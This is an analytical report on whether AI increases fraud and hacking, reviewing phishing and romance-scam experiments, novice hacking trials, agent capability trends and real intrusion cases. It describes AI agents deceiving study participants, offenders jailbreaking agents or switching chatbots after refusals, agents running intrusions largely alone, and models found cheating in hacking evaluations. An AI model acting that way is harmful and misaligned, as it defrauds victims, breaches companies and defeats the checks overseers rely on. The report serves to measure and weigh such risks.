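These losses grow quickly as potential victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the fraudster is fairly good at judging who will pay. If 10% of the population would pay, the fraudster profits most by pursuing about a quarter of the population, which catches 82% of the potential victims. If only 1% would pay, the fraudster does best by pursuing fewer than 2% of people, which catches 34% of them. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces the number of actual victims about 24-fold.

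AI could change this by letting fraudsters hold conversations with little effort. In the invented example below, a fraudster chooses between two emails, and everyone who falls for the scam pays $1,500.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who eventually pay | 10 | 5 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $20 | −$5,000 | $6,500 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $0.10 | $14,900 | $7,495 |

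The plausible email loses money with human staff, but with a chatbot it earns about twice as much as the absurd one and has twice as many victims. The fraudster should switch to the plausible email once a conversation costs less than about $7.90. This agrees with Herley's model, in which an attacker whose attempts cost nothing has no reason to exclude anyone, as with ordinary spam, Herley's example.

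Chatbots would also weaken a defence that Herley recommends, which is to waste fraudsters' time with false replies. If 500 volunteers pretended to be interested, they would cost this fraudster $10,000 if staff handled the conversations, but only $50 if a chatbot did.

This assumes that the chatbot is as good as a person at leading someone towards a payment. Even if it is, it doesn't help the fraudster turn the attack into cash, which, as Herley notes, often takes effort for each victim. If the fraudster in the table can receive only five payments, the plausible email brings in no extra money, however little effort the conversations take.

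Herley's explanation may also be wrong. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed, since a collection of scam emails shows only what fraudsters send. Perhaps beginners send most of the clichéd emails because they lack the means to do better, and a few more original emails are much more profitable.

If Herley is right, fraudsters could have written better emails but chose not to, so AI's fluent writing gives them little by itself, and most of the gain comes from holding conversations with less effort. If the objection is right, clichéd emails are a sign of low skill, and even a chatbot that only improved the writing could help the least skilled fraudsters.

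### When technology did change crime

Technology has sometimes changed crime a great deal, so a theory that explained only why tools fail would be of limited use. Victims of the first known ransomware, which spread on floppy disks in 1989, were told to post money to a post office box in Panama, which was a poor way to collect from thousands of strangers. The criminals behind CryptoLocker, which spread in 2013, accepted bitcoin. Victims could pay them directly, with no money mule in between and no bank able to reverse the payment. The gang also didn't need to find a buyer for anything, because the victims paid to get their own files back.

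This history supports the idea that a technology matters most when it relieves a bottleneck. Bitcoin made break-ins much more profitable, even though it didn't help anyone break into a computer. Gangs still have to turn the cryptocurrency into ordinary money without getting caught. The research that Sundriyal and colleagues review describes launderers as one of several separate trades in the ransomware business, alongside malware developers, negotiators and brokers who sell access to victims' networks.

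A bottleneck in one crime offers limited reassurance, because offenders who can't get round it can switch to a different crime. Florêncio and Herley published their analysis of mules only two years before CryptoLocker appeared. They may have been entirely right about stolen passwords, but the shortage of mules did not protect people from a crime that needed none.

Cybercrime-as-a-service is another, closer precedent because it did reduce the skill that offenders needed, though the change took years. Someone who saw beginners struggle with the early tools might have concluded that the tools would never matter much. Beginners now struggle with AI coding tools, which could be an early stage of a similar change, although the later stages may not follow.

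The obstacles that protect fraud victims hardly apply when the AI's output is itself the harm. Someone who makes a sexual image of a real person without consent doesn't have to deceive anybody, receive a payment or launder money, so the crime can be complete soon after the software produces the image. Competition among offenders doesn't protect victims either, because one offender's image doesn't make it harder for another to create more.

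Hughes and colleagues distinguish between harm that requires specialists to adapt a model and harm that the public can do with a model as it comes. Child abuse offenders have adapted models by retraining them to get round their restrictions, using methods that run on ordinary home computers. In early 2026, people used an unadapted model, the Grok image generator built into the social network X, to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent, which led to calls for a ban on the platform. Offenders need so few steps to harm someone this way that the most important obstacles are the safeguards that developers and platforms choose to build.

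## Do messages and conversations written by AI deceive more people?

Offenders have to deceive someone before they can move stolen money, and a fluent chatbot looks most useful to them at this step. AI could raise the share of people each message deceives, lower the cost of each message, or let offenders approach victims whose language they don't speak. Most experiments have measured only the first of these effects, usually by counting how many people click on a link. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers compared the AI with.

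### Where the 54% figure comes from

Microsoft has published a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails, 4.5 times the 12% it gives for standard attempts. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeats both figures and adds a claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three figures match results in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Microsoft's click rates therefore almost certainly come from one experiment with 101 people.

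Heiding and colleagues recruited students and other people connected with universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. The first group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The second received an invitation, written by human experts, to apply for research work. For the third, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and used it to write them a personalized email, a technique known as spear phishing. The same tool wrote the fourth group's emails, but a person could correct them before they were sent.

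The click rates were 12% for the spam, 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the AI's emails and 56% for the AI's emails with human corrections. The AI's emails did 4.5 times as well as the spam, but no better than the human experts' email. Both beat the spam because they made a relevant offer from a plausible sender. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* wrongly says in its full headline that AI phishing beats "human ones" by that factor.

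The numbers are also very imprecise because the groups were small. The 12% is three people out of 26, and one more click in that group would have cut the AI's advantage over spam from a factor of 4.7 to 3.5. The tie with the experts is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the AI being 28 percentage points worse to its being 27 points better. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal report on the same 101 people, so it does not independently confirm the results.

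### A larger test with a human competitor

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger experiment on the 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of the university's regular training against phishing. Given only an email address, the researchers' software searched the web for it, summarised what it found about the person and wrote an email to match. The researchers used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor because they assumed a careful criminal would avoid commercial services that might detect the activity.

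The researchers found public information about 4,010 employees. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personal emails to 100 of them, chosen at random, using the same information as the AI and spending seven minutes on each. Most of the others with public information received an AI-written personal email. The remaining employees received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by AI.

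| Experiment | AI-written email | Compared with | AI click rate | Comparison click rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Personal | Adapted spam | 54% | 12% | 4.5 |
| Heiding and colleagues | Personal | Human expert's email | 54% | 54% | 1.0 |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic | Human's generic email | 3.7% | 4.1% | 0.9 |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personal | Human's generic email | 10.0% | 4.1% | 2.4 |
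| Czybik and colleagues | Personal | Human's personal email | 10.0% | 24.2% | 0.4 |

AI-written emails did much better than human-written ones only when the AI's were personalized and the human's were generic. When both were generic, there was little difference. When both were personalized, the human-written emails got more than twice as many clicks each.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this is probably too high. Everyone who received a personal email had some public information online, while most people who received a generic one had none, and the two groups may differ in how readily they click. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information. Among these employees, the click rate was about 7% for the AI's generic email and 5% for the human's. Compared with these fairer baselines,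 AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.

More information about a person did not make the AI more persuasive. Employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of personal emails, while those with shorter profiles clicked on more than 12%. Czybik and colleagues found that when the model had more material, it paraphrased more and its emails matched the facts about the person less closely. Employees with a large public presence may also be warier.

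The university had warned its staff to expect phishing, which probably lowered all the click rates. Heiding's volunteers were expecting marketing emails and may have clicked more freely. The difference between 54% in one experiment and 10% in the other therefore doesn't show that AI had become less persuasive.

The human's 24.2% comes from only 99 delivered emails by a single author, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Czybik and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Heiding's group, in which click rates reached up to 44% for GPT-4's emails and up to 79% for emails people wrote using psychological techniques. In three comparisons with a skilled human, AI therefore did worse in two and equally well in one.

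None of these experiments used the best models of late 2026. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than their small models had. They treat the click rate that the human writer achieved as an upper bound for better models, but there is no obvious reason why AI couldn't beat an email that a researcher wrote in two minutes.

### Older adults

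In 2025 Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive (Reuters report, carried by Carrier Management, 2025). *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 people, or 11%, clicked on at least one of the emails.

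This result can't measure uplift because nobody in the experiment received an email written by a human. Reuters offered a rough benchmark from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients had sent millions of simulated phishing emails to their own employees and deceived 5.8% of recipients. The 11% isn't directly comparable because it is a rate per person, and each volunteer had received up to three emails. The rate per email was 12 out of 268, or 4.5%, slightly below the benchmark.

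Even this comparison is weak, because office workers differ from retired people and the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful. The experiment shows that chatbots would write emails that deceived some older people, but not whether a competent fraudster or an old template would have deceived just as many.

### A week of conversation

A scam email only has to work once, but a romance scammer may need to keep someone's trust for months. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could do this in scams where offenders befriend or romance a victim by text message, then steer them into a fake investment.

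They told participants that they would chat with two people for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was in fact an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with delays and typing mistakes to make it seem human. The other was a university employee with six hours' training in the scammers' methods. Both kept the conversation platonic, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

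Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's, or ten people and four. Participants also rated the AI higher for emotional trust and sent it most of their messages. One described it as "a very good listener". A few suspected that it was a machine, but nearly all of them changed their minds after it made excuses.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can be more persuasive than a person, but it has several weaknesses:

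- The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, so some participants may just have preferred one app to the other.
- The human partners were not experienced scammers. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that criminals with months of practice would probably have done better.
- Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and the ones who stayed had agreed to keep talking. In a real scam, many targets stop replying within the first few messages.
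- Installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending someone money.

The difference of six people could also be due to chance. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard statistical test gives a 3% chance of a gap at least this large between two equally persuasive partners. If nobody installed both, the chance is 18%.

The experiment may also understate AI's advantage. Real scammers often hold dozens of conversations at once, so they can give each victim less attention than the human partners did. An AI can reply to everyone at length. If victims trust whoever gives them the most attention, AI could raise scammers' success rate as well as lower their costs.

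### Cloned voices

There is less evidence about phone calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes controlled experiments with ViKing, a system that combines a language model with a synthetic voice and makes the calls itself. ViKing got sensitive information out of people "at substantial rates". This is evidence that automated calls can work, but uplift depends on how much more they get than a human caller would have got from the same people.

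In *ScamAgents* (2025), five people rated how plausible and persuasive 50 AI-generated conversations and 50 transcripts of real scam calls were. But reading a transcript is very different from answering an unexpected call, and the researchers used simulated victims to measure the scams' success.

Some research on email has the same problem. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious they found AI-written emails and real phishing emails, rather than sending the AI's emails to their intended targets, which would have raised serious ethical concerns. The real emails came from a shared database. If emails get into such a database mainly because someone recognised them as phishing, the comparison leaves out the most convincing emails written by people.

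A clone of a relative's voice might deceive people far more effectively than a stranger's synthetic voice, but none of these experiments tested this. British losses from scams that begin with a call or text have fallen, which is a reason to doubt that voice cloning has had a large effect on total losses so far, but we can't tell from this decline how often a cloned voice succeeds.

### The same success at a lower cost

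The evidence that AI lowers costs is much stronger. In the German experiment, a personal email written by AI cost about three cents, so at a click rate of 10% each click cost about 30 cents. The human needed seven minutes per email and got a click from about one in four, or 29 minutes of work per click. Even at $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use, each of those clicks would cost $2.64. The AI's click rate was less than half the human's, but each click cost about a ninth as much.

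The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable has much weaker support. Heiding and colleagues assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136. They had no good data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so they used the rates at which legitimate websites turn visitors into customers. On their most favourable assumptions, an offender would earn $338.60 an hour with AI, about 55 times the $6.10 an hour from emails written by a human expert.

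But this calculation assumes the expert spends half an hour on every recipient, although in the experiment the expert wrote a single email for the whole group. If we divide that half-hour among 25 recipients, the expert earns about $285 an hour and the AI's advantage shrinks to about 19%. Heiding and colleagues in effect reply, fairly, that one email would not suit a larger and more varied group. AI's cost advantage is therefore largest when every message has to be different.

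Herley's model of scam emails implies that lower costs make more people worth approaching. Harm can therefore rise even if AI makes each attempt no more likely to deceive someone. In the invented example below, a fraudster deceives 1% of the people approached, with or without AI. Each approach costs $20 in staff time without AI and $2 with it.

| Targets | Number of people | Loss per victim | Average takings per approach | Profit per approach at $20 | Profit per approach at $2 |
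|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large savings | 1,000 | $5,000 | $50 | $30 | $48 |
| Moderate savings | 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 | −$10 | $8 |
| Small savings | 20,000 | $500 | $5 | −$15 | $3 |

Without AI, only the people with large savings are worth approaching. The fraudster deceives ten of them and takes $50,000. With AI, all three groups are profitable, so the fraudster deceives 310 people and takes $250,000. Losses are five times as large, but an experiment that compared success rates would have found no uplift.

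Harm can rise even if the AI is worse at deceiving people than a person is. Suppose it deceives only 0.5% of people. The fraudster would keep human staff for the richest group, where they still earn more, and use AI for the other two. There would be 160 victims, and their losses would triple to $150,000.

These sums hold only if the fraudster has enough accounts to receive the payments and if AI is cheaper than the labour it replaces, which it isn't always. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in Southeast Asian scam operations, most of them victims of trafficking. Insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying AI companies for automated access to their models. The interviews ended in 2025, and the barrier will weaken if AI prices keep falling.

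AI may replace most of the labour in the same operations long before it can run a whole scam. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, mostly by text message and from scripts. Senior staff then took over to extract the money, a stage that insiders considered too important to leave to a machine.

### Victims in new languages

Translation is one of the main things scam workers already use AI for. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish messages, draft replies and write to people in languages including Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. Three former forced labourers described similar uses to Reuters.

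This could let a gang with no Portuguese speakers approach people in a whole new country. A test of click rates among English speakers would not measure that increase in the number of people the gang can reach. Heiding and Lermen tested only English prompts, and all of Gressel's participants reported being proficient in English.

The size of the gain is unknown. Before chatbots, gangs could already use translation software or recruit people who spoke the language. A chatbot probably handles affection and slang better than that software, which matters in a romance scam, but the interviews can't show how many more victims this produced.

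### From a click to a loss

None of these experiments measured stolen money, and an offender's message has to get past several defences before the victim loses any. The first is the spam filter, which the experiments mostly bypassed. Czybik and colleagues arranged for the university's filter to let their emails through. When they tested the filter on 3,949 of the emails, it flagged only one, so it would have given almost no protection against this campaign.

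AI might improve phishing filters. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would be far too high for an office that depends on email.

Romance scams are harder for filters to catch, because most of the conversation is friendly and harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 AI-generated conversations that imitated the early stages of such a scam. The tools flagged some of them, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a joke for harassment.

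Training may help staff more against familiar scams than against personalized ones. At the German university, 4.1% of employees clicked on the generic email written by a human, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% in two similar exercises in 2024. Better awareness could explain the drop, but so could holidays and unused accounts. Many more of the university's employees clicked on personalized emails. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the authors work, recommends including personalized attacks in training and assuming that some accounts will be compromised anyway.

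Someone who clicks and gives away a password may still lose nothing. Microsoft (2025) reports that multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, blocks over 99% of unauthorised attempts to access accounts. That figure covers every kind of attempt, including crude password guessing, so it doesn't mean that 99% of phishing victims are safe. Banks can also stop a fraud at a later stage. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old who clicked on one of the Reuters emails, had once given his card details to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

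Such defences reduce the number of victims, but they don't necessarily reduce AI's relative advantage. Suppose 10,000 ordinary emails produce 400 clicks and 10,000 AI-written ones produce 1,000. If one click in ten leads to an attempted payment and the bank stops 90% of those, the ordinary emails cause four losses and the AI-written ones cause ten. The bank has prevented most of the harm, but the risk ratio is still 2.5.

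The ratio would fall if AI mainly attracted extra clicks from people who were merely curious. If the additional 600 people were only half as likely as the others to attempt a payment, the AI's emails would cause seven losses instead of ten, and the ratio would be 1.75. The ratio would rise if a personal message also made victims more willing to pay. An experiment that measures only clicks can't show which of these happens.

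## Does AI help unskilled people break into computers?

Most people lack the skill to break into a company's network, so an AI that supplied it could create many new offenders. Aguirre and colleagues tested this in the hacking trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted a set of hacking challenges. Half could use leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

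The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Three were complete attack chains, in which each task led to the next. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, despite having eight hours to work on them. AI's effects on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

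In a trial of this size, even an 18-point gain can easily be due to chance. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and 48% finished with AI compared with 30% without it. The 95% confidence interval would run from 3 points worse to 39 points better. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. If the two skill groups were about the same size, the 13-point gap between their gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

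Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. Both figures could be too low if AI helped slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, because their times would make the AI group look slower.

### Further, but not to the end

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without helping them equally with every later task. This kind of uplift could still increase crime by keeping beginners from giving up, and RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

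Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, found a clearer effect by counting the steps people completed. They let 38 novices choose from eight simple hacking tasks and compared attempts made with AI-written code to attempts made with only the internet. Over 101 attempts, people with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

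A second analysis treated each task as a separate small experiment and was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a random person with the code would get further than a random person without it. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, the value that means no difference.

Counting steps makes it easier to detect modest help. If AI helps someone complete four steps of a six-step attack instead of three, a trial that counts only completed attacks will miss the improvement. The drawback of counting steps is that an offender who stops after the fourth may still be unable to steal anything.

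Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best ones. Some of that could be regression to the mean, the tendency of people who do unusually badly once to do better next time, with or without help.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one beginner, a computer science student and one of the paper's two authors, for almost a year as she attempted contest challenges with an AI agent. Her reflections suggest that the agent made it easier to start by giving her an overview and a structure, which fits RAND's idea of onboarding. A single case can't show what she would have achieved without the agent, particularly as she had about six years of experience running computer systems.

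Half of the participants with AI in the RAND trial had a request refused, and 40% of that half needed at least three more attempts to get an answer. Because the chatbots had their safeguards in place, the trial may understate what the same people could have done with a model that refused nothing.

### When the agent does the work

The same challenges became easy within months. Sperisen and colleagues gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

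The trial's participants had to run the commands a chatbot suggested, report what happened and notice when something went wrong. Suppose an attack takes 40 of these exchanges and a novice handles each correctly 95% of the time. The chance of getting through all 40 without a mistake is only 13%, even if the chatbot's advice is perfect. An agent runs the commands and reads the results itself, so the novice's mistakes no longer matter.

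The models had improved as well, so the retest can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting them act. It also didn't test novices using the agent. But if a novice can install Claude Code and type similar prompts, uplift on the harder chains could be close to 100 percentage points, because almost nobody had completed them before. Sperisen and colleagues expect some non-technical people to find the installation daunting, though a chatbot can help with that too.

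The targets had not changed, and still had nobody defending them. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be helping defenders, which such a test does not measure.

In the retest, a model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Real intruders could exploit a half-repaired system in the same way. But any run that began with such a head start was easier than what the human participants had faced, which makes the result a little harder to interpret.

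### A contest between hacking teams

Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, has data on far more people. In November 2025 it held a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 958 human teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. The table gives the AI teams' results divided by the human teams'.

| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates | Ratio of speeds |
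|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.8 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.7 | 4.1 |

Compared with human teams, the best AI teams had the largest advantage in speed but the smallest in the number of challenges solved. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams. The title's "hinders" is still misleading, because the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was greatest when the comparison included lower-ranked teams.

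Even the overall speed result is uncertain. Hack The Box found the AI teams 43% faster by median time, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average.

The ratio of 3.2 also depends on how it was calculated. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any human team solved. Suppose half the AI teams and half the human teams solve one challenge, while 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve another. The ratios are 1 and 5, which average 3, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only 8% higher. In the real contest, among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing raises the ratio to about 2.7.

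None of these ratios measures uplift, because the teams chose whether to use AI. A team that brought a working agent in 2025 had probably prepared more than one that entered for fun, and 54% of the human teams solved nothing. Some AI teams may have been programmers with little hacking experience, which could make the comparison understate AI's effect. Without random assignment, nobody can tell which bias was larger.

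Sorting teams by rank doesn't solve this, since AI affects the ranking. A team of beginners whose agent solved 30 challenges would count as elite. The top 5% may also be a tiny group. If Hack The Box ranked the AI teams separately, only six of them were in the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. We can learn something from this about the limits of AI in late 2025, but nothing about beginners.

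### How far agents get alone

If an agent can complete an attack by itself, its user's skill matters much less. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

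Those estimates limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes models easier to compare over time but cuts off long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in early July 2026, found that raising it to 50 million tokens increased the estimated task length for frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

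The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. In May, the longest task in AISI's collection took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI also had experts estimate how long many tasks take instead of timing them. In July, it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If graders counted those runs as successes, the results would overstate the models' hacking ability.

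The institute has also built a simulated company network to test a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The AI starts with access to a small network that nobody is defending, so the tests show that models can sustain a long attack but not that they can get into a well-run company unnoticed.

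Offenders can't necessarily use the best models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic and other companies monitor their customers. Models that anyone can download have no such monitoring, and AISI found that recent ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, downloadable models could handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the best closed models can. RAND's retest used models released in February 2026, and downloadable models should have reached that level between about June and September if the lag has held. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) listed restricted access, high costs and a lack of incentive to change as barriers that were starting to fall.

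### The 2025 extortion and espionage cases

Tests on practice systems show how AI could help an intruder, but judging how much it has helped requires looking at real break-ins and estimating what the same offender could have done without it.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the spies set the strategy while Claude explored the victims' networks, collected passwords and moved from one system to another. A person directed the final removal of the data.

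Critics of the November report, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other defenders could check. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* quotes a report by experts who knew of no fully autonomous attack and described agents in research losing track of what they were doing. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, in which people still made the important decisions.

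A state-backed group could have hired hackers to do this work, and states were stealing secrets from computers long before AI could help, so the case is poor evidence about unskilled people. AI probably saved the spies labour, and may have let them pursue more targets at once. The extortion case is more relevant because one person apparently did the work of a team. However, the evidence for this comes almost entirely from Anthropic, and skilled hackers had stolen data for ransom before.

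Guru and colleagues then studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Most offenders used Claude to prepare for an attack. For example, 67% used it to help develop malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

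The risk rating was only weakly related to the offender's technical skill, with a correlation of 0.28. Guru and colleagues infer from this that dangerous users no longer need to be skilled. But Claude judged the offenders' skill from their prompts and their use of tools, and an expert who leaves the details to an agent may write prompts as vague as a beginner's. Anthropic also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. The rating doesn't measure uplift either, because it doesn't estimate what the offender could have done with other tools.

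### Six hundred firewalls

A case from early 2026 is better evidence about offenders with limited skill. According to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AWS could read the intruder's plans and notes because they were on a publicly accessible server, and it judged the intruder's own ability to be low to medium.

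Breaking in required no advanced hacking, because the firewalls' login pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying default passwords, without any help from AI. The number of devices compromised in this campaign, 600, is therefore its weakest evidence of uplift.

AI probably mattered more after the intruder got in. The intruder used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, sort the stolen information and plan how to go further into each network. In several organisations the intruder obtained every password in the central directory. AWS says the quantity and variety of the tools would normally suggest a well-resourced team of developers. Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices* quotes the security blog Cyber and Ramen, which found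 nothing new in the individual hacking tools. The blog found it striking that someone, probably working alone, ran intrusions in several countries at once with AI helping to analyse each of them.

The intruder's notes also record many failures. When a system was up to date or didn't match the AI's plan, the intruder usually couldn't adapt and moved on to an easier target. AWS concludes that AI helped the intruder work more efficiently and at a larger scale, but didn't give them deeper skill.

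That can still do a lot of harm. Suppose one network in 20 is so badly protected that an intruder can take it over completely. An intruder who can examine one network a day will take over about two in 39 days. If AI lets the same person examine ten a day, the total rises to about 20. The success rate is still 5%, so this is volume uplift without efficacy uplift.

AWS saw signs that the intruder was preparing for ransomware, but it doesn't report that any victim paid. AWS has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells security services and lists several at the end of its report. But the report also describes the intruder's failures, which makes it more believable, because a company that only wanted to frighten customers would have little reason to include them.

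### Break-ins since mid-2026

In June 2026, researchers at OALABS reported on more than 1,000 recovered sessions in which an unskilled attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex to attack companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the attacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude worked out which weaknesses a company might have, wrote code to exploit them and checked whether the code had worked.

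The sessions show which work the human did and which the agent did, so they are better evidence of uplift than a count of victims. Someone who couldn't have written the code might have found it elsewhere or bought access to a network from a broker. But a ready-made script works only on the systems it was written for, while the agent looked for a different way into each company. Without AI, this attacker would probably have broken into fewer of the 14.

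The attacker's lack of skill also showed in the serious gaps he left in his own work, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*.

A case with far more victims came to light in October. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched the break-ins after finding the hacker's AI platform exposed on the internet. Fagerland said the agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human help. This case is better supported than most because Reuters identified the victims by examining the hacker's activity.

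Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) estimates that the campaign cost about $5,000, or less than $50 per company. Hiring people to probe 100 companies for hours each would almost certainly have cost far more. But the published account contains little about the hacker's own ability. The hacker runs an open-source platform popular with hackers and may well have been able to break into some of these sites by hand, in which case AI supplied labour rather than skill. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker had taken, and breaking into a company's website can be much less serious than getting into its internal network.

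A case from November seems closer to what people fear, a complete beginner with a powerful agent. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* summarises an investigation by the security company SOCRadar. A French speaker with almost no technical skill attacked more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls in nine days. The agent wrote the programs, and investigators found 10 GB of stolen data.

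The operator stayed closely involved, sending the agent 1,801 orders, or 200 a day, but didn't need to understand the technical details. Before agents, such a person would have needed a skilled partner willing to take that many orders. The headline's "rob" goes too far, since Faisal describes the theft of data, not money.

Safeguards sometimes delayed these offenders but did not stop them. Offenders can switch between companies' chatbots, and they need only one to answer. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that Claude at first identified one intruder's requests as malicious, but that the intruder eventually got round its defences and turned to ChatGPT when Claude was unhelpful.

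### Speed against defended targets

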